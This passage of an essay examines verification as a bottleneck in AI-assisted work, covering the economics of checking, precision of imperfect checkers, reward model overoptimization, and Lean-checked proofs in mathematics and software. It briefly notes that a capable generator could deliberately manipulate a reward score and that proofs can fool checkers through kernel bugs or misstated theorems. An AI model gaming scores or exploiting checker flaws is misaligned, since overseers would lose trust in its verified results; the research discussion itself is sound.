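As agents add measurable work, an hour of checking becomes more productive, so its pay should rise. But in a Cobb-Douglas formula like this one, each input's share of income stays constant if firms pay it according to what one more unit would add. Checkers as a group would always get the fraction 1−α of the income from effective labour. Income would shift from people doing measurable work to the owners of the agents. To predict that checking will gain a larger share, Catalini and colleagues need their further arguments about liability, provenance and market power, which they only sketch.

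Checkers might not keep their higher pay either. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts' corrections become training data that lets agents take over similar work later. An expert gains little by withholding corrections, because a competitor with similar experience can sell their own.

The model fits one broad fact about adoption, that the first AI systems to spread widely produced conversation, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. But Catalini and colleagues take wages and verification budgets as given and do not fit the model to data, so it cannot be used to estimate how large the gap is today or how fast it is growing.

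### Other candidates for the scarce resource

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether simulated testing and different regulatory procedures could shorten the trials.

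A clinical trial is itself a check, so the two views largely agree on this example. They differ over results that have already passed their checks. Kapoor and colleagues cite the resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. If that is right, more verification will not put many more of them on the road, because the obstacle is acceptance. Similarly, factories got the full benefit of electricity only after they had reorganised their floors around it, as Agrawal and colleagues note in their work on prioritised search.

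Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Good candidates are still scarce in this kind of work. When the share of good candidates is close to zero, a good result is very expensive even if each candidate is cheap to generate and check.

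Other economists do not expect checking or organisational change to stay scarce. In a model by Pascual Restrepo, which Catalini and colleagues summarise, AI eventually automates every task that is essential to growth. Wages then settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Total wages are at least as high as before, but labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing expands. Catalini and colleagues reply that Restrepo leaves out the cost of making sure that agents did what people wanted. The disagreement is about whether machines can learn to do that work too.

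### The evidence on jobs and pay

For about six months, one empirical study seemed to show the shift towards judgement happening inside a company. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* as a preprint, not yet reviewed by a journal. It reported that after the company gave more than a thousand scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, they moved from thinking up new materials to judging the tool's suggestions. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a March 2025 Congressional Research Service report among its documents on the case.

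The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were acknowledged in a footnote to the paper for their help, took concerns about the research to the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), published on 16 May, that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted The Quarterly Journal of Economics, to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. Student privacy rules kept MIT from publishing the outcome of its review, but it said the author was no longer at the university. Acemoglu and Autor warned against relying on the findings in academic or public discussion. The study is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that scientists are moving to judgement, and neither are later arguments that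 rest on it.

The sounder studies that Catalini and colleagues review mostly measure employment, demand and output. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Employment fell mainly where AI replaced people's work and held steady or grew where it supported their judgement, as the thesis predicts. Hui and co-authors found lower demand for freelance writing and coding. In other studies, AI assistance helped less skilled workers most and narrowed the differences in the quality of workers' output, which suggests that skill in producing such work may earn a smaller premium in future.

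None of these results shows what happened to the pay of people who check. Demand for freelance writers may have fallen because clients now pay editors to check a model's drafts, or because clients use the drafts unchecked and keep the savings. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare the pay of editors and code reviewers with that of writers and programmers as generation gets cheaper. They could also measure whether buyers pay more for checked work than for unchecked work with the same rate of defects.

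## Selecting from many candidates with an imperfect check

The cost formula assumed a check that makes no mistakes. Real checks reject some good candidates and pass some bad ones. When good candidates are rare, more bad candidates than good ones can pass, even if the check is right about nearly every candidate.

### How much of what passes is good

Precision, the share of passing candidates that are good, depends on three numbers. The base rate p is the share of candidates that are good before the check. The true-positive rate t is the share of good candidates that pass, and the false-positive rate f is the share of bad candidates that pass. Out of all candidates, a fraction pt are good and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)f are bad and pass, so

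precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 1% of candidates are good, and the check passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are good, and 90 of those pass. Of the 9,900 bad ones, 495 pass. Only 90 of the 585 passing candidates, about 15%, are good, even though the check classified about 95% of all candidates correctly.

A second check with the same error rates raises precision from 15% to 77% if its errors are independent of the first check's, because it passes 81 of the 90 good candidates and only about 25 of the 495 bad ones. If it repeats the first check's errors exactly, all 585 candidates pass again and precision doesn't change.

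Each independent check multiplies the odds that a passing candidate is good by t/f, where t is the share of good candidates that pass and f is the share of bad ones that pass. Here t/f is 18. When few candidates are good, lowering f usually helps far more than raising t. Passing every good candidate would raise precision only to 17%, while passing 1% of bad candidates instead of 5% would raise it to 48%.

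The false-positive rate also depends on the generator. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared programs from 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using the original tests as the check and a larger set of tests as the truth. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. In the example above, a better generator might raise the base rate from 1% to 5%, but if f also rose from 5% to 31%, precision would fall to 13%.

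### The generation-verification gap

If a user generates N candidates and picks one at random from those that pass, more candidates help only up to a point. Iyengar proved that, for a single problem with independent candidates,

success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the share of candidates that pass. The second factor is the chance that anything passes at all. It approaches 1 as N grows, so success can never exceed precision. With the same error rates as before:

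| Candidates | A good one is present | Success with one check | Success with two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 14.6% | 31.6% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 15.4% | 76.2% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 15.4% | 76.6% |

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage (the chance that a good candidate is present) minus the success rate. With 500 candidates, the gap is 84 percentage points with one check and 23 with two. The second check makes little difference when there are only ten candidates, because usually none of them is good.

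A check can do harm when there are very few candidates. Iyengar studied an AI agent that fixes software bugs and a language model that rates its fixes. With one attempt per bug, submitting every fix solved 32.5% of the bugs. Submitting only the fixes rated above 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the language model rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to submit instead.

The formula also implies that once one candidate has passed, generating more for the same problem does not raise the chance that a random pick is right. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first candidate that passed cut spending by 5% to 25% with about the same success.

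### Majority vote

The simplest selection rule is to generate many solutions and take the most common final answer, with no separate check. This works when correct solutions agree and wrong ones differ from each other, and it requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. It fails when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer will sometimes be the most common among ten solutions, but almost never among a thousand.

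Iyengar measured the loss from imperfect selection on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition math problems. With up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama 3 8B, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) reached 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%.

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, combined voting with a checker, a language model they had trained to judge solutions to maths problems. If the user generates N solutions and checks each M times, their rule gives answer a the score

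r(a) − α × ln(NM) / (NₐM + 1),

where r(a) is the checker's average verdict on solutions that end in a, Nₐ is the number of such solutions, and α is a constant. The second term penalises answers that few solutions reached, so a rare answer wins only with a much better average verdict. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one solver's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.0% with 16 times the computing, and to 83.3% with more.

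### Asking a model to check facts

Models are often better at recognising a fact than at recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to trace how this difference arises. The models learned to recognise the true statements before they could produce the answers. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Davidson and colleagues also call this difference a generation-verification gap, but their gap is between two abilities of one model rather than between coverage and success.

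They also tested commercial models on real events. Asked for the scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When it had to judge a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. With these rates (t at 80% and f at 12%), a check would raise precision from 50% to 87%. The 87% is probably too optimistic for a model checking its own answers, because the wrong scores in the test were altered versions of the right ones, not the model's own mistakes. At a base rate of 1%, the same check would give a precision of only 6%.

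Models have particular trouble checking facts that change. After Davidson and colleagues trained their open models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar error with the weekly Billboard chart. They rejected a random top-ten song more often than a song that had held the stated position a week earlier or later. Smaller commercial models also tended to lose more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones, so a cheap checker may have a high false-positive rate.

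### Combining weak checks

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines 33 imperfect checkers. Some are language models prompted to judge answers, and others are reward models, trained to score answers by how much people would prefer them. A plain average works poorly because the checkers differ greatly in quality. When each was used alone, the success rates of the best and worst differed by up to 37.5 points.

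Weaver turns each score into a yes or no vote, drops the least useful checkers, and weights the others by their estimated accuracy. It estimates accuracy mostly without labelled answers, from how often each pair of checkers agrees. If the checkers' errors are independent, these agreement rates and the base rate are enough to calculate each checker's accuracy. Weaver gets the base rate from labels for about 1% of the questions.

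The team generated 100 answers per question with Llama 3.3 70B on four sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions:

| Selection rule | Average success | Gap to a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 23.5 points |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 points |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 19.7 points |
| Single top-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 19.2 points |
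| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 points |

The method's weak point is its assumption that checkers make errors independently. Two checkers that accept the same wrong answers also agree often, which can lead the method to overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding checkers brought smaller and smaller gains, partly because the checkers had similar biases on hard questions.

Iyengar's results varied widely by task. Picking the answer with the highest Weaver score succeeded on 86% to 93% of one set of maths problems, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it succeeded on only about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from asking a single judge once. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, but they used a different set of GPQA questions and a newer generator, so the figures are not directly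 comparable.

More judges help only if they improve the ratio t/f. Iyengar compared one judge's verdict with the majority verdict of nine. On the maths problems, using the majority raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, because most of the judges accepted many of the wrong answers. The ratio got slightly worse, and success hardly changed. On GPQA, the majority verdict reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 points.

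Running the same checker repeatedly also has a limit. Shi and Jin had their checker judge each solution up to 64 times and took the majority verdict. Accuracy levelled off at about 97.5% on the 2024 AIME problems and 96% on the 2025 ones, because repetition had removed the random errors but not the checker's systematic ones.

### Picking the highest score

Many systems score every candidate and keep the one with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a short proof of what this gains. Suppose that score and true quality both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Quality can then be written as

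quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where the noise is independent of the score. Picking the highest score tells the user nothing about the noise, which still averages zero. The expected quality of the chosen candidate is therefore ρ times the expected top score.

The top score among 100 candidates averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, the chosen candidate's quality averages only about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Generating more candidates is an inefficient remedy, because the top score rises very slowly as their number grows. At a correlation of 0.5, it takes nearly 600 candidates to match the result of choosing from ten with a score that tracks quality perfectly.

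The formula is less reliable outside this idealised case. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's experiments, selecting from 4,096 candidates using a score with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the result a perfect score would have given. In another, language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74% with 32 candidates. Overall correlation can mislead because the choice depends on the few highest-scoring candidates. Iyengar's analysis shows that as the number of candidates grows, success approaches the precision among the highest scores, however well or badly the score ranks the rest.

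Selecting too hard can also make the result worse. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it from up to 90,000 comparisons between answers. They then picked the best of n answers by a small model's score and looked up the true score. As n grew, the true score rose and then fell, following the curve

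true gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far selection has moved from the generator's usual answers, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. The formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, also held in tests up to n = 60,000.

Random errors in the score cannot explain the fall. If they vary as much as true quality does, they account for half of the apparent gain, but under the usual assumptions true quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the small model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the score may rise with length, and strong selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. They add that a score can also fail because it rewards something that accompanies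 quality without causing it, or because a capable generator manipulates it on purpose, which they thought their models were too weak to do.

True quality does not always fall as the number of candidates grows. In small experiments, Reddy and Karmakar used a learned score to choose among candidate programs, then ran the chosen program to measure its true quality. In a very simple programming language, true quality peaked at about 512 candidates and then fell, but in a richer language it levelled off.

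More training data for the score allows harder selection, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest model, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact curve. Aouad and colleagues recommend selecting harder only as the number of comparisons grows, because a score trained on little data is too unreliable for choosing among very many candidates.

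### Paying for a reliable check

Sometimes a reliable check exists but costs too much to use on every candidate. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, worked out when to pay for it if a cheap score is also available. Let g be the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, c the cost of the reliable check, and h a candidate's chance of passing, given its score. The best policy is to check a candidate only if h is above a threshold τ, which solves

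c × average of max(h − τ, 0) = τ × g.

The average cost of finding a good candidate is then c/τ.

Suppose generating and scoring a candidate costs $1 and checking it costs $10. One candidate in ten scores high. High scorers have a 20% chance of passing the check, and the rest have a 1% chance. The threshold is then a 10% chance of passing, so only the high scorers are worth checking. Finding a good candidate this way means generating fifty candidates and checking five on average, which costs $100. Checking every candidate would raise the average cost of finding a good one to about $380.

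In practice, nobody knows these chances in advance. Dughmi and colleagues' method therefore assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. It generates a small batch, checks the top few, and moves to larger batches and more checks until something passes. They tested it on 27 maths problems and 83 programming problems, counting a check as ten times the effort of generating a candidate. It found a correct answer every time. A fixed plan with the same average effort succeeded in 74% of trials for maths and 88% for programming. The fixed plan that always succeeded with the least effort needed 2.9 times as much for maths and 5.5 times for programming.

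However, Dughmi and colleagues excluded problems for which the generator never produced a correct answer. On such a problem the method would run forever, so a real user also needs a spending limit.

### Choosing between more candidates and a better check

To decide what to buy, a team can estimate p, t and f by labelling a random sample of its own candidates as good or bad and running the check on them. If the base rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten good candidates, too few to measure t well. If nine of the ten pass, t could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The team can add good examples from elsewhere, as long as they resemble what the generator produces.

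A perfect record on bad candidates can also mislead. If none of 300 bad candidates passes, f could still be as high as 1%. With a base rate of 1% and t at 90%, precision could then be as low as 48%. A team that only needs to know the precision of its current system can label a random sample of the candidates that pass.

The next step is to compare the current success rate with precision. If the check often passes nothing, the team should generate more candidates, improve the generator or loosen the check. If something nearly always passes but is often wrong, the team needs a check with a lower false-positive rate or a second check whose errors differ from the first's. Either change may also require more candidates. In the table of one and two checks, getting close to the limit takes about 50 candidates with one check and nearly 300 with two.

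Iyengar automated this kind of decision by using a labelled pilot to choose the generator, the number of candidates and the amount of checking. When the method used a suitable model of the check's errors, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight on new problems. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because a small budget did not cover even one sample from it. The pilot has to resemble later use, so a new generator requires a new pilot.

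Over-optimisation shows up as scores that keep rising while the quality of a regularly labelled sample stays flat or falls. Winning candidates may also become unusually long or oddly alike. If the pass rate jumps after a change of generator, the new candidates may be better, or their mistakes may be harder to catch, and only fresh labels can show which. To test whether a second check adds anything, the team can give it bad candidates that the first check passed. If the second check also passes most of them, the team should replace it. When labels are expensive, the highest-scoring candidates are the most useful to label. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiments, updating the score with labels for the candidates it ranked highest took about a tenth as many labels as updating it with labels for random candidates.

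## Checking mathematical proofs and software by machine

If a check lets some bad candidates through, generating more candidates can raise the success rate of selection only up to a limit. Formal proof comes close to removing that limit. If a language model writes a thousand attempts at a proof in Lean and Lean accepts one, the user can delete the other 999 unread. The check is also fast. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one checker can check all of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, in about 100 seconds.

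### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a data type and a proof as an item of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Checking it is much like checking that a function declared to return a date never returns a price. People usually write short commands called tactics, such as "use induction" or "rewrite this side with that equation", which Lean expands into a complete proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of that proof against fixed logical rules.

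Nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel checks whatever they produce, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of formal mathematics with language models. Nobody has to trust a model that writes the proof either. Its bad guesses waste computing time, but a working kernel rejects any false step.

Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because its kernel lacked a check. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug that was already fixed in its current version. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the Lean team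 posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

A false proof can get past two separately written checkers only if both have bugs, so Lean now ships with four checkers besides its own. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, and also wrote a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. The argument is slightly circular because Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and it also assumes that set theory is consistent. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

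### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms only that a formal statement follows from the axioms in use. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, but an author can add others, including false ones. An author can also fill a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which works as an axiom that proves anything. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including `sorry`, so checking them takes seconds.

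Checking that the statement says what its author meant takes more thought. Here is a short Lean file with a mistake in it:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

theorem one_is_prime : IsPrime 1 :=
  fun d h => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp h)
```

The first line defines n as prime if every number d that divides n is either 1 or n. Under this definition, the proof of the theorem that 1 is prime is correct, because only 1 divides 1. But mathematicians do not count 1 as a prime, so the definition should also require n to be greater than 1. Every later theorem about primes in this file would use the faulty definition. For example, someone could give a valid proof that 6 factors into primes in more than one way, as 2 × 3 and as 1 × 2 × 3.

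In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small files to test for such flaws. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, one seems to prove that 1 is prime, and one contains no trick. All seven compiled without errors. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks, and rechecking the finished proof exposed a third. The other three passed every automatic check, and only someone who read the definitions could have caught them.

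Honest mistakes can be just as hard to see. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without causing an error. The code can also prove less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 290 results that came with code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever a paper came with code would be wrong for about 13% of these results, even if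 Lean's kernel had no bugs.

Buzzard's post lists four questions to ask about any such proof. Does the theorem mean the same thing in Lean as in ordinary mathematical language? Can Lean compile the file? Is the theorem proved there the intended one? And does the proof depend on a kernel bug? Eight days later, people had to answer all four for a proof far too long for anyone to read.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected frequency. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

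The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. The volunteers also exported the proof as plain data, so that no malicious code in the source could interfere, and several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted it.

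The people involved had to understand one short statement, and machines did the rest. That worked because the statement relied on old definitions that many mathematicians had already used. A theorem in a new field might depend on hundreds of definitions that nobody has vetted. Even here, the exact statement mattered. Torres describes Alpöge's release as a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions, but the communities certified only the original hypothesis in their announcement.

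Torres also recounts that on the same day, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written in ordinary mathematical prose. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Experts still have to decide whether such problems are real and whether the author can repair them.

### From a checked proof to a textbook

A proof must be more than correct to be useful to other mathematicians. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, divides problem solving into five stages. First, a proof is generated, then verified, then explained clearly. Other mathematicians then accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, the field absorbs it into its standard theory, usually in a more general form and with a better proof. Tao argues that mathematicians could leave the later stages unstated while proofs were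 scarce, because solving a hard problem usually led to those stages too.

Generation is now cheap. The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems whose contributors have solved them but never posted the solutions online. Tao reports that in its second batch, the project gave ten problems to four systems using models publicly available in May 2026, and experts refereed the answers. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The computation cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

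That result measures only coverage. If each system gives one answer per problem, the referees must read forty answers without knowing which are good. If each answer takes a day to referee, experts would spend eight weeks checking answers that took a few thousand dollars of computing to generate. The project's independence is also open to question. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded it, and that some of their money went to research grants for the referees.

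Tao expects work to pile up in front of every later stage. This has already begun with verification. A website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks many are probably correct, but a substantial number still have no expert volunteer to check and vouch for them. Several submitters say they are not qualified to do so themselves.

Lean can clear much of this backlog, and some mathematicians now wait for its verification before announcing results. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* reports that OpenAI had formulated the whole result in Lean. Computational Complexity also reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same problem, held back one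 of his results because Lean had not yet verified it.

The next backlog is verified proofs that nobody has explained. Tao finds that AI-written mathematics has nearly perfect grammar but often dwells on trivial steps and rushes through the new idea. He also warns against text that is too smooth. When a person writes up a proof, readers can see from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma where the author struggled and where they should slow down. A model that polishes the text can remove these signs along with the typos.

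Tao expects better models to write better explanations. He thinks acceptance is different because it depends on other people choosing to learn a result and build on it. AI tools could help journals filter out submissions with missing proofs or references, but he does not believe they can replace human referees. Absorption into textbooks is slower still, and Tao considers it the most valuable stage. He pointed out in a talk that engineers and physicists learn their mathematics from textbooks rather than recent papers (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026).

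Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result, even one verified in Lean, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Applied strictly, this rule would have stopped a correct proof of a famous theorem from being published. Whether that would be a loss depends on what people want from a proof.

### Whether the answer was the point

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems. They object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies which treat famous problems as a benchmark pursue the proxy at the expense of understanding. Famous problems used to be landmarks because anyone who solved one almost certainly had a new idea that others could study. The medallists add that companies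 often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or crediting earlier work. By late September, about 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's model Fable found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that illustrates their worry. The conjecture said that certain maps between spaces have an inverse everywhere if they have one near every point. Anyone who knows some algebra can easily verify the counterexample by hand, as Weinreich notes, but it is much harder to see where it came from. Checking it taught mathematicians little about why the conjecture fails.

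Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that some mathematicians want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He says he belongs to the first group and does not want to tell its members that their attitude is wrong. Yet his own story supports part of the medallists' case, because a machine that gave him a proof would have deprived him of a useful discovery. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he found patterns in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials.

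In one of the *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have never digested, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no single person fully grasps. On this view, a verified theorem that nobody understands is still a new tool. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who wrote the other response, agrees that understanding matters most but finds the complaint odd coming from a profession that has long hired and promoted people by counting their papers.

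Nguyen's argument is strong for results that people use without studying the proof. Number theorists have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true", and a proof of the hypothesis makes all of them unconditional, even if nobody can follow it. The argument is weaker for a problem like Navier–Stokes. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, observes that mathematicians chose it as a prize problem because they expected to learn a great deal on the way to a solution, and that a Lean file provides a solution without that learning.

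Charles-Albert Lehalle also points out that most papers do not settle a famous question. By his account, a paper conveys an angle on a problem, a chain of reasoning, and the arguments that support each link. For example, an author can prove Pythagoras's theorem by cutting up areas or by comparing similar triangles. Both proofs are correct, but they lead readers towards different results. A good paper also shows which links are weak, so that others can improve them, and which are strong enough to reuse elsewhere. Machines can take over the supporting arguments, but the author still has to state the angle and the chain. Much of the debate between authors and referees is about these rather than correctness.

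Max Weinreich doubts that mathematicians can leave proving to machines and still understand the results. He argues that people come to understand an argument by writing it themselves, so reading a machine's proof is a poor substitute. He also expects few volunteers to check thousands of AI-written papers, which he calls boring, and thinks companies will offer to automate the checking too. He cites Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, which Tao said drew on AI-generated thoughts. If AI takes over explanation as well, a mathematician who passes on a model's explanation may understand it no better than anyone else who reads it.

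### What a theorem means for encryption

People outside mathematics may also need experts to interpret a proof that nobody disputes. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Lean had checked the proofs. The news site The Record reported in December that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. Banks and governments are moving to lattice methods, so they needed to know at once whether those methods were still safe.

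The theorem alone did not show whether systems in use were at risk. The attack is a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, which means its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. For example, an algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs 2⁶⁴ steps when n is 256 and 2¹⁰⁰ when n is 1,024. A large data centre could manage 2⁶⁴ steps but not 2¹⁰⁰, so the same attack could be practical against one system but not another. Somebody has to compare the theorem's conditions with the lattices and key sizes that real systems use.

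The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two American standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve, and it advised organisations to keep replacing older encryption with methods that resist quantum computers. A proof checker could not have produced that advice, which depends on a forecast of later research and on the risk of keeping the older methods.

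### Tests, proofs and review in software

Programmers usually check software with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected results. Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a function gives the right answer on 30,000 random inputs, a programmer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one input in 10,000. But a function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, so it could still fail on more than a thousand trillion of them, and an attacker has to find only one of these to exploit it.

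A formal proof covers every input, but writing one used to take too much work for most software. The engineers who proved the operating-system kernel seL4 correct spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program, and wrote more than twenty lines of proof for each line of code. In *We have proof automation now*, the programmer Adam Langley (2026) argues that language models change this. He writes that once the statement is right, it hardly matters what the proof looks like, as long as it exists. An ugly proof that a model wrote overnight will do, though a very complicated one can still make the checker run out of memory.

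The statement to be proved is harder to get right for software than for most mathematics. Suppose a programmer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that statement. The programmer must also prove that the output contains the same items as the input, and perhaps that the program finishes within a reasonable time.

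Large programs often have no complete statement of what they should do. Python, for example, has a reference manual, but in unusual cases the language is in practice whatever CPython, its main implementation, does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and prove theorems about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, about 16% of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the program or corrupt its memory.

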